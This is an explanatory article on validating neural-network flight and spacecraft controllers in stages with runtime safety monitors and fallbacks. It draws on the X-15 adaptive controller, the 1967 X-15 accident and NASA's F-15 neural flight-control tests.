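# Introducing learned controllers into safety-critical control loops through staged validation and fallback

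## Learned controllers and the ordinary way a controller is approved

A learned controller is software, usually a neural network, that drives a physical system according to behaviour it acquired in training, whereas a conventional controller follows equations written by an engineer. Control engineers call the physical system the *plant*, whether it is an aircraft, a satellite, a reactor or a distillation column. Many plants are safety-critical, meaning that a wrong command can kill people or destroy the equipment. Engineers and regulators have an established process for approving the controllers of such plants, but it starts from a written account of what the controller does, which a neural network lacks. Engineers who want to use a network to control a safety-critical plant therefore validate it in stages, and at each stage they keep a trusted way to take back control.

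### Holding an altitude

An autopilot that holds an aircraft at a fixed height has all the parts of a control loop. The plant is the aircraft. Its *state* is the set of numbers that determine what it will do next under a given command: forward speed, speed along its own vertical axis, pitch angle (how far the nose points up), pitch rate and height. *Sensors* measure some or all of the state; a barometric altimeter measures height. The controller compares the measured height with the selected height and computes a *command*, here an angle for the elevator, the hinged surface on the tail that tips the nose up or down. An *actuator* moves the elevator to that angle. The aircraft climbs or sinks, the altimeter gives a new reading, and the cycle repeats many times a second.

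*Aircraft Longitudinal Autopilots* (2004), a set of MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes, gives the elevator a lag of 0.25 seconds and the engine a lag of 3.5 seconds in its fuller model. Delay is dangerous in a control loop because the controller can push the nose down for an error that has already gone. The aircraft then overshoots, and the next correction, also late, sends it back the other way. If the corrections are strong enough, the swings grow.

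The design starts from an equation for the rate of climb,

$$\dot h \approx U_0\theta - w,$$

where $U_0$ is the forward speed, $\theta$ the pitch angle and $w$ the speed at which the aircraft sinks along its own vertical axis. The obvious controller sets the elevator angle in proportion to the height error. Put that together with the equations for pitch, and it turns out that no constant of proportion (the *gain*) makes the loop stable. Part of the trouble is that raising the elevator pushes the tail down first, so the aircraft dips before it climbs. The notes therefore add an inner loop that steadies the pitch, with three gains of its own, and close the height loop around it with a very small fourth gain.

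The whole controller is now four numbers, and engineers can use the equations to predict how the aircraft will respond. After a change in selected height, it overshoots by about 30% of the change, and its height error settles to within 5% of the change after 28.4 seconds. Its damping ratio is 0.35, where 0 means the swings never die away and 1 means there is no overshoot. Such equations and gains form an *analytic specification*, a mathematical description of the controller from which engineers can derive its safety properties before anyone flies it.

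### How a conventional controller gets approved

Approval requires checking those predictions against written requirements. The US Department of Defense's *Flight Control Systems* (*MIL-DTL-9490E*, 2008) contains a typical set for piloted aircraft, although new designs now follow an industry standard, SAE AS94900. Below 30,000 feet with the wings level, altitude hold must keep the aircraft within 30 feet of its reference altitude. The autopilot must reach that accuracy within 30 seconds of being engaged or of a disturbance. While doing so, it may add no more than 0.2 g (0.5 g for the most manoeuvrable class of aircraft), and any remaining oscillation must have a period of at least 20 seconds. Autopilot responses in general must have a damping ratio of at least 0.3.

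A simple model predicts that the four-gain loop would narrowly pass, with damping of 0.35, an oscillation period of about 22 seconds and a settling time of 28.4 seconds. The comparison is rough because the notes measure settling as a percentage while the requirement is in feet (the two coincide for a 600-foot change), and because the model leaves out the actuator lag, which would worsen performance.

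Engineers guard against such errors with *stability margins*, which measure how wrong the model can be before the loop goes unstable. The gain margin is the factor by which the loop's response could exceed the modelled one. The phase margin is the extra delay the loop could tolerate, as a fraction of one cycle of oscillation. SAE AS94900 requires 6 decibels and 45 degrees at the worst flight condition, according to *An Investigation of Rotorcraft Stability-Phase Margin Requirements in Hover*, by Blanken, Lusardi and colleagues. Six decibels is a factor of two, and 45 degrees is an eighth of a cycle, or a quarter of a second if the cycle takes two seconds. At least half of each margin must remain when the most important aerodynamic coefficients are wrong by up to 20%.

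Blanken and colleagues trace these figures mostly to historical rules of thumb, with little published data behind them, and note that the CH-47F helicopter handled well with a phase margin of about 30 degrees. In their own simulator trials with ten test pilots, however, objectionable oscillations appeared at 20 to 23 degrees. So convention plays a part in ordinary approval too, but any engineer can calculate the margin from the specification and compare it with earlier aircraft.

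The software comes next. Civil aviation standards such as DO-178C for software and ARP4754A for whole systems assume that developers specify each behaviour explicitly, trace it to the code and verify it with deterministic tests, as Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*. For the altitude hold, developers would trace the 30-second requirement to a value for the height gain, then to the line of code that multiplies the height error by that value, then to a test of that line. An inspector can follow the chain in either direction.

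Nobody can test every combination of speed, height and weight in the *operating envelope*, the range of conditions in which the controller may act, so engineers test selected points. A NASA technical bulletin on launch vehicles describes the usual method. Engineers build a series of linear models along the ascent, check the margins on each, then run detailed nonlinear simulations with the parameters varied. The nonlinear simulations reveal problems that the linear models miss. The MIT OpenCourseWare notes give an example in which the throttle controls height. The linear response looks good, but it depends on throttle commands beyond what the engine can deliver, and the aircraft follows its path poorly in the nonlinear simulation.

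This analysis matters because testing alone could never show that a system meets the standard. Commercial aviation requires developers to show that safety holds for any failure more likely than one in a billion flight hours, as Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022) note in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*. A single aircraft would have to fly continuously for about 114,000 years to log a billion hours.

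### A controller that comes from training

A learned altitude hold would sit in the same place in the loop, taking in the same measurements and putting out an elevator angle. A network of layers would replace the four gains. Each layer multiplies its inputs by a table of weights, adds constants and passes the results through a simple nonlinear function. These networks are small by the standards of modern AI. Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues (2026), in *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy*, put the usual size at two to six hidden layers of 32 to 512 nodes. *Complex Aircraft Maneuvering using Reinforcement-Learning-Augmented Sliding Mode-Based Control* (2026) uses two layers, of 256 and 128 nodes, and needs one pass through them per command. Even so, the connections between those two layers alone have 32,768 weights.

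The weights come from reinforcement learning. A training program runs the network in a simulator, scores the result with a *reward function*, adjusts the weights to make high-scoring commands more likely, and repeats the process over thousands to millions of simulated runs. For altitude hold, the reward might subtract points for height error, added g and excessive elevator movement. The reward function is the closest thing to a specification that the designer writes, but the weights determine how the network actually behaves, which may not be what the designer intended.

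The trained network is a formula too, and it can be written out, but it is hard to derive anything from it. Formal methods can prove properties of neural networks in a control loop, but Hobbs and colleagues judge them impractical for complex spacecraft control because they still work only for small state spaces and short periods of time.

Most learned controllers are *frozen*, meaning that training ends before use, the weights stay fixed, and the same observation always produces the same command. Freezing helps a good deal with testing because test results still apply to the controller a month later, but it doesn't show what the network will do with an observation that no test included.

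An *adaptive controller* keeps changing its own parameters while it operates. Emami, Castaldi and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Network-based Control Systems with Application to Flight Control*, write the plant as

$$\dot x = f(x) + g(x)u,$$

where $x$ is the state, $u$ the command, $f$ the way the plant moves by itself and $g$ the effect of the command. In an indirect adaptive controller a network estimates $f$ and $g$ during flight, and a conventional formula turns the estimates into a command. In a direct one the network produces the command itself. Damage to a wing changes both $f$ and $g$, which is the main attraction of adapting. The main hazard is that fast learning makes the controller respond too strongly, driving actuators to their limits and exciting vibrations or other motions that the model left out. Evidence also goes stale, since the controller that passed the test is no longer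 quite the one that is flying. The US Federal Aviation Administration distinguishes "learned" from "learning" AI for this purpose, and Bezzecchi and colleagues report that its first approvals will focus on the frozen kind.

### Why anyone wants one

Probably nobody should use a learned controller for plain altitude hold. *Safe Learning-Based Adaptive Augmentation Control for Fixed-Wing UAV under Uncertainty* (2026) argues that where a good model of the aircraft exists, an engineer can design a stabilising controller from it, and learning one from scratch adds an unnecessary problem. The case for learning is stronger where the model is poor, or where the plant is so nonlinear that a controller designed for one operating point may not work at another.

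Recovering a fighter from an upset, meaning a departure from normal flight, is such a case. In simulated recoveries of an F-18, *Complex Aircraft Maneuvering* found the best overall trade-off with a hybrid, in which a conventional robust controller works alongside the network and a filter limits how far and how fast the control surfaces move. This is evidence for adding a network to a conventional design, a more modest claim than people often make for learned control.

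Competing goals are another reason to use a learned controller. The small satellite in Hobbs and colleagues' 2026 case study had to point a sensor at a target, keep it at least 45 degrees from the Sun and use little control effort, and one reward function can weigh all of these together. Learning may also reduce hand tuning. According to the MIT OpenCourseWare notes, successive loops interact, and the right gains are often unclear until the full controller is done. Learning replaces some of that work with other work, though, because somebody still has to tune the reward and build a simulator close enough to the real plant.

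### Too little tested to be trusted

Engineers have calculated grounds for confidence in a conventional controller before its first flight, but most of the evidence for a learned controller has to come from tests. The most informative tests happen on the real plant, where operators have good reason not to run a controller that lacks evidence. Hobbs and colleagues call this circular problem the "trust gap". The problem is especially severe in orbit. *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2022) points out that no ground facility fully reproduces space and that one collision can scatter debris that causes more collisions, so operators are reluctant to launch a prototype just to test it.

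An operator can run the network alongside the existing controller and compare their commands without carrying out the network's. This is inexpensive and carries almost no risk. But the comparison can't show how the plant behaves when the network's commands affect what the network observes next, and this feedback is what makes a control loop go unstable.

The more general answer is to keep the test safe even if the network is bad. A *safety monitor* watches the plant and the commands and, when needed, triggers a switch to a *backup controller*, which is simpler and already trusted. The monitor, the switch, the backup controller and any human who can step in make up the *fallback*. *Runtime assurance* means keeping a system safe in this way during operation, instead of proving beforehand that the main controller is safe.

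The main controller can be a person. In May 2016 a student pilot in an F-16 passed out in a turn of nearly 9 g, and the aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The system needed no model of the pilot. Hobbs and colleagues argue that because a runtime assurance system doesn't depend on a model of the controller it guards, engineers can verify it once and keep that result when they change the controller. They add that engineers still need some confidence in the controller itself.

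Operators can also limit the network's *authority*, which covers the actuators it commands, how far and how fast it can move them, and for how long. A first trial of a learned altitude hold might let the network move the elevator up to two degrees for one minute, in calm air at a safe height, with the four-gain controller as backup. A failure would do very little harm, and a success would justify a slightly larger trial.

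The work runs roughly as follows. Engineers find which safety assumptions no longer hold once a network is in the loop. They build a backup controller and a rule for switching to it, or a filter that limits or blends the network's commands. They test on the ground through analysis, simulation and real hardware, then run short trials on the live plant. They also look for ways the fallback itself could fail. They give the network more authority as evidence comes in, and after each update they work out which evidence still counts. Finally, they write an *assurance case*, a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use.

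## Adaptive and neural flight control on the X-15 and the NASA F-15

NASA has flown several piloted aircraft with adaptive controllers. The X-15 rocket plane had one from 1961 to 1967, and a modified F-15 fighter flew with an adaptive neural network in 2006. These are harder cases than a frozen network, but both programmes left detailed records of the risks the engineers feared, how they limited those risks, and where the limits caused new problems.

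### A gain set at the edge of oscillation

The X-15 dropped from under the wing of a B-52 at about 45,000 feet, climbed on rocket power to the edge of space, and glided to a landing about twelve minutes after release. Its tail surfaces had almost no effect in the thin air near the top of the climb, but they regained it very quickly on the way down. A gain high enough for thin air could therefore make the control loop unstable in thick air. Two of the three X-15s used a conventional fixed-gain system. The third had the MH-96, an adaptive controller from Minneapolis-Honeywell that set its own gain.

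The MH-96 fed the pilot's stick movement into a "model", a short formula for how the aircraft should respond, with a lag of half a second in pitch and a third of a second in roll. The controller compared the model's rotation rate with the measured rate, multiplied the difference by the gain, and used the result to move the tail. A higher gain made the aircraft follow the model more closely, so the designers wanted the gain as high as possible.

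To find that point, the MH-96 looked for the small, regular oscillation (a *limit cycle*) that appears when a loop is about to go unstable. Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, write the test as

$$y = |G_f(s)\,\delta_{ad}| - k_{set},$$

where $\delta_{ad}$ is the controller's output, $G_f(s)$ a filter that passes only the frequencies where instability would show, and $k_{set}$ the amount of oscillation the designers would accept. When $y$ was positive the gain came down, and when it was negative the gain went up. This needed no airspeed measurement and no accurate aerodynamic model. It also meant that the MH-96 aimed for a gain margin of roughly zero, where the conventional standard asks for a factor of two.

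The X-15's MH-96 adaptive control system worked well for a long time. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) covers 65 flights, up to 354,200 feet. Pilots rated the adaptive aircraft about the same as the fixed-gain ones in most phases of flight, and better in thin air, especially during re-entry. At lower altitudes, the fixed-gain system let the damping ratio vary, but not below 0.3, and pilots could not tell the difference between that and the MH-96's steady 0.5. Pilots generally didn't notice when electronic components failed in flight. Technicians once coated one side of the horizontal tail with half an inch of experimental heat shielding, and the handling stayed the same.

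The gain changer was vulnerable because it relied on oscillation as its only signal of instability. Sharp stick movements, turbulence and electrical noise all registered as oscillation and lowered the gain. On one flight, noise lowered it so far that the pilot abandoned automatic thruster control and worked the thrusters by hand. Slack in the mechanical linkage could keep the gain too high. During re-entry the gain started at its maximum and should have fallen as the air thickened, but the slack absorbed small movements, so there was no oscillation to detect until a larger disturbance occurred.

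Saturation was a worse problem. A large, slow command could saturate the electronics and mask the oscillation, so the gain kept rising past the stable value. The oscillation then grew until the actuators reached their top speed, after which it sustained itself. Because the same tail surfaces controlled both pitch and roll, one axis could use up all the available movement. NASA describes two flights on which the aircraft briefly became uncontrollable in roll for this reason. In the one it analyses, a fairly modest pitch command combined with some roll triggered the loss of control.

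### The flight of 15 November 1967

On the third X-15's last flight, its right wing pod carried an experiment driven by a commercial motor. The experiment had flown at lower altitudes without trouble. According to an article from NASA's Engineering and Safety Center, the motor contained a high-voltage part that arced in thin air and sent electrical disturbances into the aircraft's safety-critical systems.

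Dydek and colleagues describe the accident using a history of the programme and the radio transcript. At 85,000 feet the disturbance slightly degraded control, and the pilot, Major Michael Adams, switched to backups. He then rocked the wings further than intended during a planned test, and the aircraft began to drift slowly off its heading. At its peak of 266,000 feet it was pointing 15 degrees to the right. The drift continued during the descent until the aircraft was pointing at right angles to its flight path, and it entered a spin at Mach 5. Adams recovered from the spin at 118,000 feet but was left upside down in a dive at Mach 4.7. The MH-96 then went into a limit cycle that prevented further recovery, and the aircraft broke up at about 65,000 feet under loads of 15 g vertically and 8 g sideways.

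Engineers had modified a critical flight instrument for a science objective, and it did not show Adams which mode it was in. NASA calls this a primary contributing factor. Ground staff also made things worse by not telling him about the subsystem faults, because they assumed he understood the situation better than they did. Popular Science's *In a Fight Between a Pilot and his Aircraft* recounts that the accident board later recommended a heading display in the control room and medical screening of pilots for vertigo.

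### What the two reconstructions can show

Everyone agrees that the limit cycle mattered. The disagreement is mostly about why the aircraft was flying sideways in the first place.

Dydek and colleagues treat the accident as a failure of adaptive control. They simulated the aircraft and the MH-96, and modeled the electrical disturbance as an 80% loss of effectiveness in the right-hand tail surface, starting 80 seconds into the flight. The simulated X-15 drifted in heading, stayed about 15 degrees off near the peak of its flight, left the planned path and entered a spin, with the gain system in a limit cycle. They then replaced the MH-96 with a modern design that combines a conventional controller, tuned at ten points along the planned trajectory, with an adaptive part. The adaptive part accounts for the actuators' limits, so it doesn't learn from errors that arise only because a surface can't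 move any further. With this controller, the simulated aircraft completed the flight despite the same failure.

This shows that one large, lopsided control failure would have been enough to produce much of what happened. It doesn't show that such a failure occurred, since the 80% figure is an assumption made without recorded flight data from the crash. The simulation also didn't reproduce the excessive wing-rocking or the recovery from the spin. More importantly, the simulated "pilot" is a simple feedback formula that steers by the true speed and altitude. It can't misread an instrument, so the simulation can't test whether the display caused the drift. The conference paper nonetheless concludes that with modern controllers every X-15 flight would have ended safely, which goes well beyond the evidence. The journal version, *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (Dydek, Annaswamy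 and Lavretsky, 2010), more modestly offers "how and what if" scenarios.

*The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014) examines the whole system. It describes how failures in electrical power, flight control and instruments affected both the aircraft's motion and the pilot's decisions, and how those decisions led to the loss of control. The NASA review analyzed the oscillation using describing functions, a classical technique that approximates a nonlinear part, such as an actuator at its top speed, by its effect on a sine wave. Engineers can use it to work out when a loop will keep oscillating (a limit cycle). Orr told NASA that designers relying on simulation alone might have missed this case. He also said that people had considered the limit cycle harmless when they examined the flight control system by itself.

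The systems account fits the known fault better, because the fault is more naturally described as arcing that upset several electronic systems at once than as a single weakened tail surface. But this account also relies on reconstructed data, and no analysis can recover exactly what Adams saw or believed. There is also no second case for comparison. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes the accident as the only one to have killed crew on a vehicle with adaptive flight control.

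On either account, the redesigned controller would probably have helped at the end, when Adams was out of the spin and needed pitch control. The MH-96's duplicate channels protected against a broken component, but they could not help there because two healthy copies of the same gain changer would both have responded wrongly to the same signal.

### A neural network beside a conventional controller

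Nearly forty years later, NASA's Intelligent Flight Control System programme used an F-15 with canards, small extra surfaces ahead of the wing. The controller was meant to keep a damaged aircraft flyable without input identifying what had broken. *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System*, by Bomben, Smolka and colleagues, describes the 2006 flights.

A conventional controller did most of the work. It turned the pilot's stick movement into a desired angular acceleration, then ran simplified equations of motion backwards to find the surface angles that would produce it. Ordinary feedback corrected what the equations got wrong. Three small networks, one each for pitch, roll and yaw, added a correction $U_{ad}$ to the acceleration command:

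$$U_{ad} = W^T B_a, \qquad \dot W = -G\,(U_{err}B_a + L\,|U_{err}|\,W).$$

Here $B_a$ is a list of inputs, such as rotation errors and pilot commands, and $W$ is the list of weights that multiply those inputs. The second equation changes the weights whenever there is an error $U_{err}$. $G$ sets the speed of learning, and the term with $L$ pulls the weights back towards zero. The network has no hidden layers and only 23 weights, so an engineer can see what each one does, which proved valuable when something went wrong.

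The team restricted learning in two ways. A *dead zone* stopped the network from learning from small errors, so that it wouldn't keep adjusting to noise. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes report in *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project* that the team set each dead-zone threshold at 120% of the errors they saw when flying moderately aggressive manoeuvres in a simulator with a healthy aircraft. *Weight limits* capped each weight, and therefore how much the network could contribute through any one input.

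Neither measure protects against a broken computer. The F-15's flight control system had four redundant channels, but the network ran on a single experimental channel. The worst case was a *hardover*, a sudden command that drives a control surface rapidly in one direction and holds it there.

### The floating limiter

The first defence was a monitor that returned the aircraft to its conventional control laws whenever speed, altitude, acceleration or another quantity left its permitted range. *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test*, by Larson, Burken and colleagues, reports that this was too slow in simulation. After an injected nose-up hardover, the monitor tripped at 6 g, but momentum carried the aircraft to about 10.5 g. After a roll hardover, the monitor never tripped because sideways acceleration stayed just inside the limit. The pilots had asked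 for disengagements to add no more than 2 g vertically and 0.5 g sideways.

So the team built a second monitor that watched the network's command instead of the aircraft's response. The *floating limiter* works like this:

1. When the network engages, the limiter places a window around its command. Inside the window the command can change as fast as it likes.
2. The window keeps trying to centre itself on the command, but can only drift slowly. A large, gradual correction, such as retrimming a damaged aircraft, carries the window along with it.
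3. If the command moves quickly in one direction, it catches up with the edge of the window. The limiter then holds it to the drift speed, starts a timer and tells the network to stop learning.
4. If the command is still pressing on the edge when the timer runs out, the conventional control laws take over. Larson and colleagues give 0.10 seconds for pitch and 0.25 seconds for roll and yaw.
5. Outside the window are fixed limits. A command that crosses one causes immediate disengagement.

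With the limiter in place, the simulated pitch hardover peaked at about 2.3 g. In another simulation, in which the aircraft was already destabilised, the limiter reduced the peak from 11 g to about 2.5 g. It also kept loads on the forward fuselage well below 80% of the design limit; without it, they exceeded 200%.

The drift speed was a compromise, because the team wanted a tight window before any failure and a looser one afterwards, when the network had to compensate for the failure. In pitch, the permitted drift started at 1 degree per second cubed (the unit for the rate of change of an acceleration command). With the tail surface locked at its trim position, it rose to 50 for three seconds and then to 90. The team tuned these settings to the type and size of the failure, which it knew because it had chosen the failure for the test. That information would not be available after real damage,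 and the network was meant to work without it.

In flight, Bomben and colleagues found no nuisance disengagements with normal piloting and a few with aggressive flying.

### Building up to the rated flights

The team simulated two kinds of damage. One reduced or reversed the canards' response to angle of attack, which made the aircraft less stable in pitch. The other locked the left stabilator, one half of the moving horizontal tail. Because the two halves control both pitch and roll, a pitch command then produced about half the usual pitch response and substantial unwanted roll.

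The F-15 test team kept to altitudes of 15,000 to 35,000 feet and speeds from 275 knots to Mach 0.95, having dropped a planned supersonic region because of limited resources and design difficulties. They first flew the conventional research controller around this envelope with the networks off. The pilots tapped the controls to check for structural vibration, swept the stick through a range of frequencies, then made progressively tighter turns and loaded rolls. The team next tested the networks with no failure, then the canard failures, and finally the locked stabilator, increasing the severity at each stage. Before pilots rated a failure, they engaged it in level flight and practised disengaging in turns and rolls. Fully engaging a test could take 14 switch and button presses. The control room cleared each selection and then checked it on its own instruments.

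The team also worried about structural loads, since a network might produce a combination of surface angles that no designer had considered. They tried to run a model of 45 component loads on board as another safety monitor, but the flight computer didn't have enough memory. Instead, they flew only where the model predicted loads of no more than 70% of the design limit, and monitored its predictions live from the ground. Most measured loads stayed under 70%, but a few on the ailerons reached 84%. Prediction errors were fairly low-risk there because an overloaded aileron actuator gives way before the structure does, a protection the stabilators lack. Bomben and colleagues later concluded that the model wouldn't have been accurate enough for an onboard monitor anyway.

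The possibility of a sudden disengagement also shaped the tests. In formation flight, the pilots stayed two aircraft widths from the other plane, farther than usual, to leave room for a jolt. The team locked the stabilator no more than 4 degrees from its trim position, because after a larger failure the return to the conventional controller would have been too violent. This limit was sensible, but it reduced the evidence the tests could provide, because the conventional controller could cope with such mild failures and there was little left for the network to improve.

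### What the pilots reported

Two pilots scored each task on the Cooper-Harper scale, which runs from 1 (excellent) to 10 (loss of control). Scores of 1 to 3 mean the aircraft is satisfactory as it is. Scores of 4 to 6 mean the pilot can do the task adequately but has to work too hard. Scores of 7 to 9 mean the pilot cannot do the task adequately with a tolerable workload.

The network generally helped in pitch with the most severe canard failure flown in these evaluations. In formation flight, Pilot A's score for moving into position improved from 2.5 to 2, and the score for holding it precisely improved from 3 to 2. Both matched the scores for the undamaged aircraft. Pilot B's score for holding position improved from 4 to 2, but the score for moving into position worsened from 3 to 4.

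The locked stabilator gave a much less favourable result. These are the scores for holding a precise position in formation:

| Stabilator locked at | Pilot | Network off | Network on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trim | A | 5, then 3 on a later flight | 3 |
| Trim | B | 4 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
| 2 degrees from trim | A | 3 | 2 |
| 2 degrees from trim | B | 3 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
| 4 degrees from trim | A | 3 | 3 |
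| 4 degrees from trim | B | 3 | 4 in pitch, 4 in roll |

Pilot B scored pitch and roll separately only with the network on, so there are no exact scores without it to compare with his two 7s. But his comments leave little doubt that he had run into a *pilot-induced oscillation*, in which the pilot's corrections and the aircraft's response fall out of step and feed each other. Pilot A had no such trouble in roll. In a harder task, tracking a target aircraft in a 3 g turn, Pilot A's scores for getting onto the target improved from 5 to 3 with the stabilator locked at trim. With it locked 2 degrees from trim, Pilot B's pitch score for the same task worsened from 2 to 5.

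In Pilot A's first row, his score without the network went from 5 to 3 between two flights because he had learned to fly the damaged aircraft. That change is as large as most of the effects attributed to the network, which limits how much we can conclude from these results. Bomben and colleagues suggest bringing in guest pilots who have not flown with the severe failures before.

Bosworth and Williams-Hayes found the cause of the 7s. They took the weights recorded in flight, froze them in a model of the aircraft and changed them one at a time. One weight, which fed roll motion into the pitch command, was distorting the roll response. Setting it to zero fixed the roll response but lost the weight's benefit of reducing unwanted pitching. Strengthening a different weight, in the roll network, fixed the problem with no apparent drawback. The dead zone, a restriction added for safety, had kept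 the network from making this change. The team had set its threshold for a healthy aircraft, and the roll errors stayed below it even while the pilot was in an oscillation.

Each pilot's flying produced different errors and therefore different weights, so two pilots testing the same failure were testing slightly different controllers.

### Better margins, but no settling

The network produced its best result in later flights with larger canard failures. Bosworth's *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft* reports stability margins measured with the canard response reversed and multiplied by 1.5. Without the network, an 18% fall in the loop's gain would have made the aircraft unstable, and the phase margin was 17.4 degrees. With the network, the aircraft could tolerate a 44% fall, and the phase margin was 46.3 degrees. These margins are close to the conventional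 standard for an undamaged aircraft, which requires a gain margin of 6 decibels (a fall of about 50%) and a phase margin of 45 degrees.

These figures assume constant weights, but when the pilot repeated a test manoeuvre, the weights kept changing and one reached its limit. The loop gain also kept rising, which reduced the margin at high frequencies and could eventually have excited structural vibrations. The network did not measure its own stability margin, and Bosworth notes that it would respond only once oscillations began. The MH-96 had also relied on oscillations as a warning, but it was designed to induce them.

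### The follow-on designs

*Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws* (Burken, Hanson and colleagues) traced the growing weights to a poor choice of inputs. One input included the output of the ordinary feedback controller, which came from the same error that drove the learning. That output and the error usually had the same sign, so the weight grew in one direction. Delays of about 50 to 60 milliseconds between the computers increased the error, and so the weight, until the aircraft oscillated. The original weight limits and large dead zones were partly meant to contain this.

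The redesign removed that input. It also

- replaced the separate dead zone on every input with one per axis, set at 2 degrees per second for roll;
- added sideslip to the yaw network;
- slowed learning during aggressive manoeuvres;
- made every weight decay slightly at each step, so that unneeded ones would shrink away.

With the stabilator locked at trim, the largest roll-rate error in a series of banked turns fell from about 14 degrees per second to 7. The average score for precise formation flying, where lower is better, was 4 with no network, 5 with the first network and 3 with the redesign. Burken and colleagues say that a definitive rating would need more data, which seems right given the small number of flights, but the tracking-error measurements also suggest that the redesign helped.

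NASA next tested a simpler adaptive controller, without a neural network. In 2013 it flew an F/A-18 with prototype control software for the Space Launch System, its large new rocket. The software added an adaptive part to a fixed-gain controller. This part strengthened the controller's response when the rocket strayed too far from its intended attitude and weakened it when motion appeared at undesirable frequencies. The weakening resembles the MH-96's method, and NASA acknowledges the influence. But the new design kept the fixed-gain controller as its base, and engineers could relate the adaptive part directly to classical stability margins. NASA reanalyzed the 1967 accident in parallel with these flights to check which lessons applied.

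The F/A-18 flew more than 100 rocket-like trajectories. A separate controller made it pitch as slowly as the rocket would and reproduced the attitude errors of both normal and extreme launches. Because the aircraft only imitated the rocket, the flights are better evidence about the algorithm running on real flight hardware than about the rocket itself.

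## Finding which safety assumptions no longer hold

On both NASA aircraft, an assumption that failed in flight caused the trouble. The MH-96's designers assumed that a loop near instability would oscillate detectably, and the F-15 team based its dead zones on the errors of a healthy aircraft. A team planning to use a learned controller can look for such assumptions beforehand, starting with the ones behind conventional approval. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021) reviewed the aerospace standards to find them. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the document concluded that the traditional methods don't give enough confidence on their own.

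| Assumption | Why it held | What a learned controller changes | Partial replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every piece of code traces to a requirement | Developers wrote the requirement first | Training sets the weights, and no weight serves a particular requirement | Requirements for the whole network; records of data and training |
| Test coverage of the code is informative | Code that no test ran pointed to a gap | One test can run the whole network | Coverage of operating conditions |
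| Behaviour between test points resembles behaviour at them | A few gains vary smoothly | Commands can change sharply between similar inputs | Training for smoothness; checks during operation |
| Linear stability margins describe the controller | The loop is nearly linear around each flight condition | The network's response varies with its input | Margins found by simulation; training with a guaranteed margin |
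| The simulator matches the plant | Margins absorbed modest errors | Training builds the errors into the controller | Varied simulators; hardware tests |
| The design goal expresses the safety requirement | Engineers checked the design against separate requirements | Training ignores whatever the reward leaves out | Better rewards; limits outside the network |
| The approved controller stays the same | Software changed only when someone edited it | Learning in use, or retraining, can change every weight | Freezing; new evidence after retraining |

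### Requirements and test coverage

Nobody can trace a network's weights back to requirements the way an inspector traces ordinary code. The loss of traceability becomes obvious when the controller does something that is not in the requirements.

In *Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Attitude Control of Fixed-Wing UAVs*, Bøhn, Coates and colleagues (2021) flew a learned controller on a 3.8 kg drone and found that the drone rolled more slowly to the left than to the right. Their simulator had exaggerated the twisting force from the propeller, so the controller had learned to counteract more force than the real aircraft produced. Reading the code would not have revealed this cause. They supported the explanation by training a new controller without the propeller force and flying it briefly.

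*Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024) lists evidence that could fill the gap. This includes requirements for the component's function and operating environment, representative and accurate data, and performance results during training, after training and after conversion into flight software. The paper covers only networks trained on labelled examples and then frozen, and it doesn't specify how much evidence is enough. Reinforcement learning has no fixed set of examples because the simulator generates the data during training, so much of the argument about data quality would have to be about the simulator instead.

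Structural coverage measures how much of a program the tests have run. In conventional software, a branch that no test reached means either a test is missing or the code does something nobody required. In a neural network, every neuron takes part to some degree in every calculation, so a single test case can give 100% coverage, as Bezzecchi and colleagues point out. It is more useful to check which combinations of speed, height, wind and equipment failure the tests included.

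### Between the test points

For a controller with four gains, engineers can calculate how the response changes between two tested speeds. A network could give very different commands for two nearly identical inputs, and tests on either side might miss the jump.

If engineers knew the fastest rate at which the behaviour could change (its *Lipschitz constant*), they could space their checks closely enough to rule out surprises. The difficulty is the number of checks. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, work this out for a *safety certificate*, a function of the state that can prove the plant will stay in a safe region. With Lipschitz constant $L$, precision $c$ and $d$ state variables, a simple grid needs about

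$$(L/c)^d$$

points. If $L/c$ is 100, the five state variables of the altitude hold require 10 billion points. The drone's network took 14 measurements from each of the last ten time steps, or 140 inputs. Even two values per input would give about $10^{42}$ combinations, though most could never occur in flight.

Henzinger and colleagues instead check the certificate during operation, and only over the region the plant could reach in the next moment. Checking a single path takes about $L/c$ points, or 100 in this example. Their monitor warns before the plant leaves the certified region, as long as each check finishes before the next measurement arrives. They demonstrated it on a satellite rendezvous task.

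### Stability margins

Gain and phase margins describe a linear loop, in which doubling the error doubles the response. A network's response may rise steeply with small errors and level off for large ones, so a margin calculated in level flight may not apply in a steep turn. *Reinforcement Learning Optimized Flight Control for Interception of High-Altitude Maneuvering Targets* (2026) warns that a nonlinear system can pass the linear checks and still be unstable at some flight condition. The risk grows as the aerodynamics become more nonlinear, for example at hypersonic speeds.

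Engineers can measure stability margins directly in simulation. *A Domain-Knowledge-Aided Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach for Flight Control Design* (2019) does this for a neural autopilot by raising the gain or the delay until the loop becomes unstable. Each result applies only to the simulated manoeuvre and flight condition, so engineers have to repeat the measurement across the operating envelope.

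Engineers could also restrict what the network can change. In one version of the interception controller, the network only adjusts the gains of a conventional controller. This version performed worse than the one that gave the network full control. However, engineers could limit the adjustments so that all the resulting gains have adequate linear margins, and then use a certification procedure much like today's.

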